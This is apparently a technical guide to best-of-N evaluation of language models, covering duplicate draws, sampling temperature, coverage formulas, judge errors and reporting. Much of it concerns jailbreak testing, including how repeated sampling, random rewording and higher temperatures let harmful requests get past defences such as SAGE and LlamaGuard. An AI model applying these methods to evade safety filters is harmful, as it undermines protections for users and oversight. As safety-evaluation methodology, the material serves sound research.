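Pooling cells can hide a defect in the same way. In the round where Zhang and colleagues found copies, 6 of 18 cells were defective, so 600 of the 1,800 combinations of cell and item contained copies. If the other 1,200 had ratios near 1, the median over the whole round would also have been near 1.

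For a later set of randomly reworded prompts, Zhang and colleagues report a median of 100 distinct prompts per item and a minimum of 88. The minimum shows that even the least varied item had plenty of variation.

### Readings from a repaired experiment

After raising the temperature to 1.0, Zhang and colleagues measured ratios of 0.97 to 1.00 in their main cells. The lowest came from Llama-3.3-70B with the self-assessment defence SAGE. In a separate experiment that changed SAGE's wording, the lowest ratio was 0.79, which they attribute to a wording that pushed the model towards a stock refusal.

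They give no ratio for the defective cells, only the number of distinct prompts. Their results therefore show the ratio when sampling works but not how far it falls when the draws are copies, so they can't be used to set a cut-off between the two cases. It also remains unclear whether the ratio would have caught the original defect, since the prompt count revealed it.

Zhang and colleagues want a low ratio to trigger a warning instead of an error, because an effective defence can also produce a low ratio. Some defences return the same refusal whenever they block a request, so all the blocked draws have identical responses. A check that rejected every low ratio would discard the strongest defence results.

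In their counts, the ratio was very low for one such defence, LlamaGuard-3, a classifier that either passes each request to the tested model or returns the fixed refusal. With the fixed template, it blocked all 100 draws on 86 of the 100 items, so the median item had one distinct response, which gives a ratio of 0.01. With prompts that changed on every draw, it blocked all 100 draws on 47 items, and on the others it most often let through a single draw. The median item then had two distinct responses, the refusal and one answer, for a ratio of 0.02. The response ratios are almost the same in the two cells, but each item had 1 distinct prompt in the first cell and 100 in the second.

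Zhang and colleagues also list uniform refusals by the tested model itself as a harmless cause, citing Gemma under SAGE. That example is less convincing because Gemma under SAGE was one of the main cells, so its ratio after the repair was at least 0.97 even though it refused 97.3% of draws. At temperature 1, refusals with the same meaning evidently still differed by a few words.

### When independent attempts give the same response

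Draws can be independent without being diverse, because independence concerns how the draws came about, not how much their results differ. A fair coin tossed a hundred times gives at most two different results, even though every toss is independent.

The expected number of different responses in N independent draws is the sum, over all possible responses, of 1 − (1 − q)^N, where q is the probability of that response. The table applies this to some simple cases with N = 100.

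| What the model returns | Expected different responses | Distinct-response ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" or "no", equally likely | 2 | 0.02 |
| The roll of a fair 20-sided die, as a number only | 19.9 | 0.20 |
| The same short refusal 90% of the time, otherwise a new text | 11 | 0.11 |
| A new text every time | 100 | 1.00 |

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) call identical answers "collisions". They point out that people would also give identical answers if asked to complete the phrase "as busy as a".

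The length of a repeated response helps to distinguish a chance match from a copy. If two independent draws agree on each successive token with a probability of 0.95, they will match on an entire five-token answer 77% of the time, so repeated short answers are little evidence of copying. They will match on an entire 300-token answer only about once in five million times. A hundred draws make 4,950 pairs, so even one exact match among long sampled responses would be surprising and would suggest a shared seed or a cache, unless the text is a stock refusal.

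### Counting different meanings

Differently worded responses can also give the same answer. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 1,100 prompts that allow many good answers, such as a request for a riddle. They took ten independent draws per prompt at temperature 1 and counted the *functionally different* responses. Two responses are functionally different if someone who had read one would probably still benefit from reading the other.

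Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 different responses out of ten and GPT-4o averaged 2.88. Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model, averaged 6.74. When asked for the best car of 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid five times in five different wordings. Those five draws are independent attempts with a distinct-response ratio of 1.00, but they all give the same answer.

In the *NoveltyBench* experiments, the researchers also kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one each time. Three leading models then produced about as much variety as a group of eight people. This method gave the most diversity, even though its draws weren't independent.

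Coverage can be correct even when the draws contain few distinct meanings. Suppose a model answers a mathematics question with 42 on 90% of draws and with the correct 43 on the other 10%. A hundred draws contain only two distinct answers, but the formula for independent attempts still correctly gives coverage at 10 as 1 − 0.9^10, or 0.65. The success rate already reflects the model's tendency to repeat itself, so discarding repeated answers before applying the formula would distort the result.

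Meanings are also much harder to count than strings. *NoveltyBench* trained a classifier on 1,000 pairs of responses its researchers labelled by hand. The software uses it to compare each new response with one example from every existing group, adds the response to the first group that matches, and starts a new group if none does. The classifier agreed with people on 79% of 100 test pairs according to the paper's main text, but 71% according to its appendix.

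Such errors build up over a hundred draws. Suppose the classifier misjudges 20% of pairs that share a meaning and 20% of pairs that don't, and its errors are independent. If all 100 responses have the same meaning, it will typically split them into three or four groups. Once there are five groups, it will wrongly place a response with a sixth meaning in one of them about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8^5). The count is therefore too high when the responses vary little and too low when they vary a lot.

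Small samples cause undercounting even with a perfect classifier. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) considers a model whose second most common meaning is half as likely as the most common, whose third most common is one-third as likely, and so on. With five meanings, ten draws miss one of them on average.

Another method converts each response into an *embedding*, a list of numbers meant to represent its content, and compares the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended queries for *Artificial Hivemind*, at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to a query was above 0.8.

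Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar average, 0.805, for 15 more recent models asked to write metaphors, but they dispute what it means. They reanalysed responses from the earlier study and measured the similarity between answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how they identified the ideas, and 20% to 32% of these pairs were above 0.8. A tester who treated every pair above 0.8 as one answer would therefore merge many answers that express different ideas.

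Even when responses are compared by content, the measured diversity depends on which responses are included. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each of 750 responses compared time to. River appeared in 80.5% of them, and many other comparisons appeared less often. They summarised the spread with an *effective number*, which would be 3 for three equally common comparisons. It was 6.23 for all the responses but only 1.86 when they excluded those with several metaphors or none.

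Best-of-N testers can report the number of distinct meanings among a model's answers to describe how varied the answers are. They shouldn't use this number to detect copies, because it can be low even when the draws are independent, and a poor classifier can inflate it.

### When copies look different

Long greedy responses cause the opposite failure, because serving noise has more chances to change them. The table covers 100 greedy draws from a fixed prompt, with the one-in-10,000 chance of a change at each token from the earlier example. It assumes that no two changed responses are identical.

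| Response length in tokens | Draws that noise changes | Distinct-response ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.64 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 0.96 |

The ratio rises from 0.02 to 0.96 even though the draws in every row repeat one greedy attempt. For a reasoning model that writes 30,000 tokens, the ratio alone would look as good as the readings Zhang and colleagues got after their repair.

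Real ratios can be lower because noisy responses tend to split at the same near-ties and follow the same few branches. Thinking Machines Lab's greedy responses about Richard Feynman had a ratio of 0.08, which is low enough to raise suspicion.

The point where two responses first differ is a better clue to whether they are independent than the number of distinct versions. The Feynman responses shared their first 102 tokens, but two draws sampled at temperature 1 usually differ much sooner. With the probabilities given earlier for the word after "So long and thanks for", two draws would differ at that word 67% of the time. A tester can count how many opening tokens each draw shares with the first draw and report the median for each item.

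A long shared opening is a reason to check the seed and temperature that the software actually sent, but it doesn't prove copying, since models often begin with a stock phrase or restate the question. If the settings show greedy decoding and P is 1, the draws are copies that differ only through serving noise, whatever the distinct-response ratio.

### Four cells compared

The cells in this table are invented. Each has N = 100, and the counts are medians over its items.

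| Prompts | Decoding | Distinct prompts | Distinct responses | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Greedy | 1 | 4 | One attempt, with a little serving noise |
| Fixed | Sampled at temperature 1, new seed per draw | 1 | 98 | Independent attempts |
| Varied | Sampled, behind a defence with a canned refusal | 100 | 6 | Independent attempts, mostly blocked |
| Fixed | Greedy, long answers | 1 | 95 | One attempt, with a lot of serving noise |

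A tester who accepted every ratio above 0.9 would get two of these cells wrong. They would reject the varied prompts, although each draw tested the defence on a new request, and accept the long greedy answers.

With four distinct responses, the short greedy cell probably contains one main text and three variants. The tester can check this by listing how often each text occurs. If one text accounts for 95 draws and the variants share its opening, serving noise almost certainly caused the differences. If the texts have nothing in common and occur 25 times each, the settings file may be wrong, and the draws could be four sampled responses that a cache returned repeatedly.

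The sampled cell has 98 distinct responses because two draws repeated earlier texts. Such repeats are unsurprising for items with short answers. If the responses run to several pages, the tester should look at the repeats, because the sample may include a few stored or resubmitted draws.

For the cell behind the defence, the tester should count the canned refusals separately by matching their exact text. If 95 draws received the refusal and the other five all differ, the refusals explain why there are only six distinct responses. If 40 received it and the other 60 contain only five texts, the refusals don't explain the low count. The diagnosis in the table would then change, and the tester should check the tested model's sampling.

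Counting responses cannot identify the long greedy cell. Identifying it requires knowing both that there was a single prompt and what the temperature was, so readers could not spot the problem if a tester published only the ratio of 0.95.

### Successes per item

The labels provide a second check that works even without the response texts. The tester counts the successes among each item's N draws, then plots how many items had each count from 0 to N.

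If all N draws for an item are exact copies and the judge is consistent, the item gets either 0 or N successes. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) notes the same pattern for greedy sampling. Independent draws almost never produce this result on an item of middling difficulty. If the true success rate is between 0.05 and 0.95, the chance of 0 or 100 successes in 100 draws is below 1%.

Partial copying restricts each item's count of successful draws to multiples of the number of copies. If each item's 100 draws are five attempts stored 20 times each, the count can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100. If four workers shared a seed, every count is a multiple of four. Independent draws can also produce the counts in between.

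LlamaGuard-3's decisions show a similar contrast. With the fixed template, it passed every draw on 10 of the 14 items where it passed any. With varied prompts, it never passed more than 41 draws on an item. These counts are of passes, not successes, but they show the difference between repeating one decision and making a hundred separate ones.

One part of a system can repeat its decisions across draws while another part makes fresh attempts. In a different cell with the fixed template, the defence used another classifier, WildGuard, which passed 60% of the draws. These came from exactly 60 items, so WildGuard must have made essentially the same decision each time it received a given prompt. The tested model, sampling at temperature 1, then generated a new answer each time a prompt passed. In the final labels, 42 items had no successes, 57 had some but fewer than 95, and only one had 95 or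 more. Plotting the defence's decisions and the final labels separately shows which part of the system varied.

A noisy judge can move items out of the piles at 0 and N. In Yagubyan's repeated comparisons of response pairs, two judge models changed their verdicts even at temperature zero. On average, 2.8% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on a question differed from its majority verdict, as did 7.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's. All of GPT-4.1-mini's changes came from 7 of the 29 questions, and its verdicts on one of these split evenly. If the draws were copies, a judge like that would leave most items at 0 and N and scatter a few between them. If identical texts have different labels, the judge caused the scatter.

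Many items can succeed on every draw or on none without any copying, because some are easy and others are impossible. Zhang and colleagues found two groups of items even in their properly sampled data, one that succeeded on nearly every draw and a long tail that succeeded only rarely.

To tell which explanation is right, the tester can rerun some items from each pile with new seeds and an empty cache, keeping everything else the same. Suppose an item succeeded on all 100 draws. If those draws were independent, the item's success rate is almost certainly above 0.95, and nearly all 20 new draws should succeed. If they were copies of one lucky response to an item with a success rate of 0.5, about 10 of the 20 will succeed.

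The tester learns less from a single item in the pile at 0, because 20 more failures are likely whether the item is hard or impossible. A group of these items is more informative. In the earlier forecasting example, success rates follow a Beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4. With that distribution, about 7% of the items with no successes should gain at least one in 20 new draws if the original 100 draws were independent, compared with about 48% if the original draws were copies of a single sampled attempt.

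New seeds have no effect on a greedy run unless the tester also raises the temperature. That changes the items' success rates, so if items left the piles, the tester couldn't tell whether the new seeds or the new success rates were the cause. For a greedy run with a fixed prompt, the settings and the number of distinct prompts already show that the draws are copies.

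## Choosing the temperature and other sampling settings

With fresh seeds and no response cache, draws from a fixed prompt are independent at any temperature above zero. Coverage at 100 can still be much higher at one temperature than at another, so a tester has to choose a temperature that suits what the result is meant to describe.

### Whose attempts the result describes

The right sampling settings depend on whether the evaluation is testing a product or the model inside it. Suppose a company runs a homework helper at temperature 0.3 and its customers can't change the setting. A test of the helper should use 0.3, along with the company's top-p, length limit and system prompt. But for a test of the model, 0.3 is only one company's choice, and a hundred draws at 0.3 may miss answers that the model gives fairly often at temperature 1.

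The tester also needs to know whether users control the temperature. Most people keep the default, but someone willing to send a request a hundred times may well change the temperature too. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can set any temperature. If a safety test uses only the default temperature, it measures what ordinary users get and may understate what a persistent user could get.

The choice of temperature matters less if the software picks a new prompt at random for each draw, because the attempts are then independent at any temperature.

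### Equal success rates with different coverage

Raising the temperature can increase coverage even if each draw is no more likely to succeed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* tested this by repeating a study by Huang and colleagues, which had reported that some decoding settings make chat models more likely to answer harmful requests. Huang and colleagues had counted a request as a success if any of several responses succeeded, so the number of tries could have produced the effect.

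The new experiment used the same 100 requests and 49 decoding settings. The settings varied the temperature, top-p or *top-k*, which restricts each pick to the k most probable tokens. The researchers collected 49 responses to each request under each setting, or 240,100 per model. They also added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, because the earlier study had stopped at 1.0.

For Llama 2 13B Chat, about 20% of single responses succeeded under almost every setting, and the rate changed noticeably only at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with the temperature and with larger values of k and p, which let the model choose from more tokens.

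Two invented settings show how this can happen. Under both, a single response succeeds 20% of the time on average over 100 requests.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates of the 100 requests | 20 at 1, 80 at 0 | All at 0.2 |
| Average single-response success | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Coverage at 10 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| Coverage at 49 | 0.20 | Over 0.999 |

Greedy decoding produces setting A, where each request either always succeeds or always fails, so further draws can't help. Under setting B, every request has a real chance of succeeding on each draw, and 49 draws almost always include a success.

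As the temperature rose, the measured single-draw success rate fell for many requests, while more requests moved from a rate of practically zero to a slightly higher one. Suppose one request falls from a rate of 1 to 0.7 and ten others rise from 0 to 0.03. The average single-draw rate stays the same. The first request will still almost certainly succeed at least once in 49 draws, and each of the other ten now has a 0.78 chance of doing so (1 − 0.97^49). On average, nearly eight more requests count as successes.

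*Comparison requires valid measurement* attributes the higher success rates to the combination of varied sampling and many tries, not to the decoding settings alone. The pattern also appeared on a second set of 160 requests. On the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, however, the single-response success rate rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings had some effect of their own on that model.

Judge errors may explain part of the rise in coverage, since more varied responses give a judge more separate chances to pass a failure.

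Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a newer model with a different judge. They tested Llama-3.1-8B with the self-assessment defence SAGE at temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0. Single draws succeeded 4.76% of the time at 0.5 and 4.69% at 1.0, but coverage at 100 was 55% at 0.5 and 67% at 1.0. A repeat at 1.0 with a new seed gave 69%, so the 12-point gap is probably not due to chance.

### A baseline with the same number of tries

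*Comparison requires valid measurement* also used repeated sampling to check Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 ways of rewriting harmful requests. That comparison gave each method about 50 tries per request but took only one response to each unmodified request. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the unmodified requests succeeded 31% of the time.

The new test sent the same 160 unmodified requests to that model 50 times each at temperature 2.0. At least one of the 50 responses succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 rewriting methods had a reported success rate of 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. Much of the apparent advantage of rewriting a request may therefore have come from the extra tries.

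The 83% and the 88% came from different judges, so they can't show which approach works better. The researchers expected the judges to agree on most responses but couldn't check this without the original judge. Temperature 2.0 adds doubt because it can produce incoherent text that a judge may pass. Many of the 160 requests were also fairly harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, so answering them is weak evidence of unsafe behaviour.

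Even so, the single-response baseline was too weak. If a method gets 50 tries, the unmodified request should get 50 too, at a temperature that lets the responses differ.

### What happens at temperature zero

In the fixed-prompt tests by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced coverage at 100 by 12 to 23 requests out of 100 on each of the four undefended models.

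The judge failed to label 102 of the 10,000 temperature-zero draws for Llama-3.1-8B and 44 for Qwen. The missing labels could raise the Llama figure by at most one request and couldn't change the Qwen figure.

Serving noise can raise the temperature-zero figures well above the success rate of one greedy response. On Qwen at temperature 1, about 52% of single draws succeeded. If the greedy response succeeded at about the same rate and every temperature-zero draw were an exact copy of it, about 52 requests would have had a success. The recorded number was 86, so serving noise would account for the other 34. This estimate is rough, because greedy responses may succeed more often than sampled ones. But the gap between a hundred real attempts and one greedy attempt is probably wider than the two reported figures suggest.

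Temperature matters less when the prompt changes on every draw. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) compared temperatures 1 and 0 on 159 harmful requests, with random changes to the prompt on each of up to 10,000 draws. On text models, using temperature 0 lowered the success rate by between 0.7% (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7% (Gemini 1.5 Pro). In a separate test, they sent each request unchanged 500 times at temperature 0, and the extra draws added very little.

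The varied prompts made the attempts independent at both temperatures, so duplicate draws can't explain the drop on Gemini. Sampling must have given some requests a better chance of success than greedy decoding did. A tester who varies the prompt but uses temperature zero may therefore miss successes that users would find at a higher temperature.

### Why the best temperature depends on N

The best temperature can depend on the number of tries. For a model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that coverage was highest at a temperature of 0.2 with one try and 0.8 with 100 tries. They explained that a higher temperature produces more varied programs, and coverage counts a problem as solved if any one of the programs is correct.

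With independent draws, an item with success rate p has coverage 1 − (1 − p)^N at N. Coverage rises with p, so the temperature with the highest p is best for that item at every N. Jeong (2026), in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, credits this point to earlier work and builds on it. Variety therefore can't be the whole explanation for why the best temperature for a test set changes with N. If draws are independent and the judge is perfect, it can change only because different items respond differently to temperature.

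When a small rise in temperature changes an item's success rate p, the item's coverage changes by about N(1 − p)^(N − 1) times as much. At N = 1 this multiplier is 1 for every item. At N = 100 it is practically zero for an item with p = 0.5, because at least one draw will almost certainly succeed anyway, but it is about 61 for an item with p = 0.005. With many draws, the best temperature is therefore the one that suits items with a low success rate.

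One of Jeong's invented examples has equal numbers of easy and hard items. The setting t runs from 0, the lowest temperature considered, to 1, the highest. Raising t lowers the success rate on easy items and increases it on hard ones.

| Setting t | Success rate, easy items | Success rate, hard items | Coverage at 1 | Coverage at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.425 | 0.972 |
| 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.375 | 0.990 |
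| 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.350 | 0.983 |

With one draw, the lowest temperature is best because raising it lowers the success rate on easy items more than it raises the rate on hard ones. With ten draws, at least one attempt at each easy item will nearly always succeed even at the lower rate, so improving the rate on hard items matters more.

The best temperature can also fall as N grows. In another of Jeong's examples, a fifth of the items are easy at low temperatures, but raising t to 1 cuts their success rate from 0.7 to 0.1. The other items improve from 0.2 to 0.8. With one draw, t = 1 is best because most items gain. With more draws, the failures that remain at t = 1 are mostly on the formerly easy items, so the best t falls to 0.72 at N = 3 and approaches 0.42 for very large N.

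Jeong proves that the best temperature can't fall as N increases if two conditions hold. A rise in temperature must always give harder items at least as large a proportional benefit as easier ones, and coverage must have a single peak as the temperature changes. Jeong doesn't test any language models, so it's unclear from the paper how often real test sets meet these conditions.

Most measurements since Codex also show that the best temperature rises with N. *CarBoN* (2025) grouped problems into five levels of difficulty and found that higher temperatures worked better for harder problems and for larger N. Low-temperature draws are still independent, but extra ones add little when each item's success rate is close to 0 or 1. *CarBoN* compares taking many of them to buying 100 lottery tickets with the same number, which would be accurate only if the draws were exact copies.

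Coverage with many draws typically rises with temperature up to a point, after which the added noise outweighs the benefit of variety, according to *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis* (2024). *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) tried temperatures from 0 to 1.2 and found gains that seemed to level off near the top of the range. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022), a temperature of 0.8 already lowered coverage at 100 draws for a model with 2.7 billion parameters. A tester therefore can't assume that the temperature of 0.8 from the Codex experiment will suit another model.

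If different items do best at different temperatures, a tester could spread the draws over several. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* found that the best possible mix usually did only slightly better than a single temperature tuned for the number of draws. Most testers can therefore use one temperature, which also makes the result easier to interpret.

### When the temperature is too high

High temperatures give very unlikely tokens a much larger share of the probability. Suppose 10,000 tokens would make no sense at some point in a response, and each has a millionth of the top token's probability at temperature 1. Together they are 1% as likely as the top token. Doubling the temperature replaces each ratio with its square root, so at temperature 2 each nonsensical token has a thousandth of the top token's probability, and together they are ten times as likely as the top token.

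A small chance of a bad token at each step adds up over a long response. A 300-token response has about a 74% chance of avoiding bad tokens if the chance is 0.1% per token, but about a 5% chance if it is 1%. Because the model builds on its earlier tokens, one bad token can ruin the rest of the response.

Zhang and colleagues decided not to test temperature 1.5 because at that setting their 8-billion-parameter model no longer reliably ended its responses before the length limit. The results would have reflected that failure as well as the effect of more varied sampling.

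For programming problems, incoherent text mostly lowers coverage, because broken code fails the unit tests. In safety testing, it can raise reported coverage if the judge mistakes it for a harmful answer, since one mistake among N draws is enough. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the judge in Huang and colleagues' study wrongly passed responses that contained only special markers, such as the one that ends a text. Huang and colleagues filtered those responses out, but a response that mixes nonsense with words from the request is harder to filter automatically.

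If coverage rises at a high temperature, the tester should read a sample of the newly successful responses and count how many make sense. A high share of responses that hit the length limit is another warning sign, and the tester can measure it without a judge.

Top-k and top-p can remove unlikely tokens. In the example above, a top-k of 50 would exclude almost all of the 10,000 nonsensical tokens. A top-p of 0.95 would keep most of them if the software applied the temperature first, because those tokens would then hold most of the probability. In a best-of-N test, a cut-off can also exclude a token that a successful response needs, which makes that response impossible to draw however large N is.

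Setting top-k to 1, or top-p to a tiny value, selects greedy decoding at any temperature. *Comparison requires valid measurement* included a top-k of 1 in its settings and still found occasional differences between responses, possibly because the software split the model across several GPUs and used a 16-bit number format. Some requests therefore had success rates between 0 and 1 even though sampling could not have caused the variation.

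### The default, temperature 1 or a tuned value

The deployed default is the right choice for measuring what users of a product receive. It is a poor standard for comparing models because default temperatures range from 0.3 at Cohere to 1.0 in vLLM, and a model could score higher because it was sampled at a higher temperature.

Temperature 1 is simpler to interpret because, with no top-p or top-k cut-off, the software samples from the model's unmodified probabilities. It also makes new results easier to compare with published ones, since Hughes and colleagues used it for their main experiments and Zhang and colleagues adopted it when they repaired theirs. But it may not give the highest coverage, and it may be too high for a small model that writes long answers.

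Sampling settings tuned for N are best for measuring what a model can do in N tries. Settings tuned for N = 1 are unsuitable for reporting coverage at N = 100, because the best settings for one draw may leave the success rate on hard items close to zero.

A thorough temperature search requires many responses. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tested every temperature from 0.1 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1 on mathematics, programming and reasoning problems, with 1,024 responses per question at each temperature. It took only one response per question at temperature zero, since more would be copies of the same greedy attempt, for a total of 12,289 responses per question. Most testers can try three or four temperatures on a small set of items and use the subset formula to estimate coverage at the N they plan to report.

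The tester should tune the sampling settings on items that are not in the final test. If 12 temperatures were equally good and each measured coverage had an independent error of about 2 percentage points, the highest of the 12 would be about 3 points too high on average, because picking the highest result favors runs that were lucky.

| What the result is about | Suitable temperature |
|---|---|
| A product whose users can't change the setting | The product's own value |
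| A service whose users can change the setting | The default for ordinary users, and a tuned value within the allowed range for persistent ones |
| What an open-weight model can do in N tries | A value tuned for that N on separate items |
| Whether one way of preparing prompts works better than another | The same value for both, usually 1 |

A tester who can do only one run for a fixed prompt and isn't testing for a particular product should normally use temperature 1. A safety tester should then describe the result as coverage at that temperature, because another setting might produce more successes.

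### When the provider controls the temperature

Many hosted models don't allow temperature zero. Most of the commercial deployments in Suzuki's survey either rejected the setting or ignored it. A tester who gets an error message at least knows that the setting didn't take effect, but if the service silently ignores it, the tester may record the wrong temperature.

The tester can check whether the service applies the temperature setting by sending a prompt with several plausible short answers a hundred times at each of two permitted temperatures. With the probabilities in the earlier example, "all" should follow "So long and thanks for" about 44 times in 100 at temperature 1 and about 81 times at 0.2. Chance alone would hardly ever produce such a large gap. If the mix of answers is almost the same at both temperatures, the service is probably not applying the setting.

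Differences between responses are harder to interpret for a reasoning model, because the provider may sample the hidden reasoning at one temperature and the final answer at another. The answers can then vary even if the tester's setting has no effect on the reasoning. The tester can see that the responses differ, but not which temperature caused the differences.

If a service rejects a temperature setting, the tester should leave it out of the request and record that the provider chose the temperature. The draws can still be independent attempts, although a low distinct-response ratio on items with long answers would cast doubt on this. The result applies only to the service as it ran on the test dates, since the provider could change the hidden setting without changing the model's name.

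A tester who needs more variation can randomly reword the request for each draw, although the result then describes a user who rewords the request instead of resending it. If an open-weight model is served with a fixed temperature, the tester can avoid the restriction by running the weights on other hardware. Only the provider of a closed model can supply a version with an adjustable temperature, so an outside tester may have to ask for special access.

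### The same settings for every arm

When Zhang and colleagues repaired their experiment, they raised the temperature in both arms, although only one arm contained copies. If they had raised it only in the defective arm, any difference between the arms could have come from the temperature instead of the way they prepared prompts. Measurements by Hughes and colleagues suggest that this error could have been large on some models, even though the other arm already varied its prompts.

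The same rule applies to top-p, top-k and the length limit. Zhang and colleagues limited responses to 3,072 tokens for Gemma and 16,384 for the other models because Gemma can process less text at once. Both ways of preparing prompts had the same limit on Gemma, so the comparison between them was fair. Comparing Gemma with another model is less reliable, although typical responses were far shorter than either limit.

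When the temperature is hidden, the tester can't verify that two arms used the same value. Alternating draws between the arms helps, because if the provider changes something partway through the test, both arms will be affected. If the tester finishes one arm before starting the other, such a change could look like a difference between the arms.

Equal settings can still favour one arm. One way of preparing prompts may work best at temperature 0.6 and another at 1.2, so a test at 1.0 doesn't show which has the higher coverage at its own best temperature. To find out, a tester can tune each arm separately, using the same candidate temperatures, number of tuning draws and set of items kept out of the test. Otherwise, the tester can run both arms at a second temperature to check whether the ranking changes.

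The same temperature can produce very different amounts of variation in different models. If one model gives its top token a probability of 0.99 and another gives its top token 0.44, sampling at temperature 1 will almost always pick the top token from the first model but will pick a different token more than half the time from the second. Lowering the second model's temperature to make the responses equally varied would hide a real difference between the models. A tester can instead run both at temperature 1 to compare them as trained, or tune each model's temperature by the same procedure to compare the best coverage each can reach.

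## Repairing, reporting and reading a best-of-N result

A tester who finds copies in a finished evaluation can keep some results but has to discard those that depend on having made many attempts. Every stored response still came from the model, so a success among the copies is real, and the success rate of a single attempt is still valid.

### What survives and what doesn't

The single-attempt success rate should be labeled according to how the copies arose. If they came from greedy decoding, it is the success rate of one greedy attempt. If they came from a repeated seed or a cache, it is the success rate at the temperature that produced the original response. The sample size should be corrected to the number of separate attempts, not the number of rows in the log.

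Coverage at N and the expected number of tries to the first success are not valid when the draws aren't independent. Zhang and colleagues compute the expected number of tries for each item as (M + 1)/(c + 1), where c of the M stored draws succeeded. This is the average position of the first success if the draws are put in random order. They then take the median over the items with at least one success. An item with 4 successes in 100 draws gives 101/5, or 20.2 tries. But if all 100 draws for each item are exact copies and the judge is consistent, every item with any success has 100 of them, and the formula gives 101/101, or 1. The median is then also 1, which implies that successes typically come on the first try, however rare they really are.

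If only some draws are copies, the tester can keep one record of each separate attempt and recalculate. In the earlier example of four workers with a shared seed, suppose one of an item's 25 separate attempts succeeded. Coverage at 10 is 0.35 with the uncorrected counts (4 successes in 100) and 0.40 with the corrected counts (1 in 25). After the correction, the tester can report coverage only up to N = 25. The tester should use the seeds or cache records to decide which draws to remove, because independent attempts can also produce matching outputs.

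### Rerun, restate or exclude

Rerunning the evaluation is the only repair that produces the missing result. In a comparison, this usually means also rerunning the arms that had no defect, so that all arms have the same settings. Zhang and colleagues reran all 18 cells, which took 180,000 responses, whereas replacing only the six defective cells would have taken 60,000.

They later found another reason not to mix old and new cells. After they corrected an error in a prompt template, coverage in one cell fell from 67% to 61% in one new run and 59% in another. They therefore compare results only within the same round of testing.

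A tester who can't rerun the evaluation, perhaps because the provider has retired the model, can restate the result as a single attempt without new draws. In a comparison, the tester then has to restate every arm. An arm with 100 independent attempts per item can supply a single-attempt rate from the same draws, but its coverage at 100 can't be compared with an arm that has only a single-attempt rate.

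If a result can be neither rerun nor usefully restated, the tester should exclude it. Zhang and colleagues excluded the affected cells from an earlier round on models that read images, explicitly preferring this to publishing them with a caveat. With a caveat, readers would have known that the coverage figures were wrong but not what the right figures were. For example, a reader who knew that 16 requests got past SAGE on Llama-3.1-8B at temperature zero couldn't have worked out that 59 would at temperature 1.

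### What to report

According to *Comparison requires valid measurement*, two success rates can be compared if the quantities they estimate are worth comparing and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. Readers can't check either condition without knowing how the tester made, combined and judged the draws. A best-of-N report should contain at least these entries.

| Entry | Why readers need it |
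|---|---|
| Number of successes on each item | They can recompute coverage at any N up to M |
| N and M | If N equals M, a single lucky draw can decide whether an item counts |
| Distinct prompts per item | If there is only one, the prompt can't make the draws differ |
| Distinct-response ratio | A low value can expose copies that the listed settings don't reveal |
| Temperature and other decoding settings | These can change coverage even when the single-draw rate stays the same |
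| Seed policy | Sending one seed with every call produces copies at any temperature |
| Cache policy | A cache can return the same stored response for every draw |
| Resets between agent runs | Leftovers from one run can help or block the next |
| Judge, with its measured errors | More draws give the judge more chances to pass a failure |
| Stopping rule | Stopping at the first success inflates the share of successes |
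| Interval over items | Repeated draws on an item don't add new items to the sample |

The seed policy has to specify how the software used the seed. In their settings table, Zhang and colleagues list seed 42 for 43 of 67 cells and seed 1337 for the other 24, and note that they didn't log the seed for one group of experiments. As in the earlier case of seed 0, readers can't tell from these details whether every call used the same seed. However, the high distinct-response ratios rule out wholesale copying in the main cells.

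The entry on the judge should also record how failed judge calls were handled. The evaluator Zhang and colleagues used scores a failed call as "safe", so running out of credit with the judge's provider would make a model look safer without producing an error. They recommend checking that the number of judged responses matches the number of draws, that the software could read every verdict without a fallback, and that the run finished successfully. On 100 responses, their judge's agreement with one author's labels was 0.68 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But none of those responses came from a best-of-N run or from any of the four tested models, so the judge's error rate over 100 draws is unknown.

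Confidence intervals can be too low even when the draws are independent. Zhang and colleagues resample the items and then redraw each item's successes at its observed rate. The redraw can remove an item's only success, but it can't add a success to an item that had none, so the intervals are too low. In a simulation with 100 items, a true single-draw rate of 1% and true coverage of 63.4%, their nominal 95% intervals contained the true coverage only 4% of the time. The tester can avoid this bias by resampling only the items and keeping each item's coverage as measured. If no item succeeded, resampling gives an interval of 0 to 0, so an exact binomial interval is better. For 0 successes on 100 items, its upper end is 3.6%.

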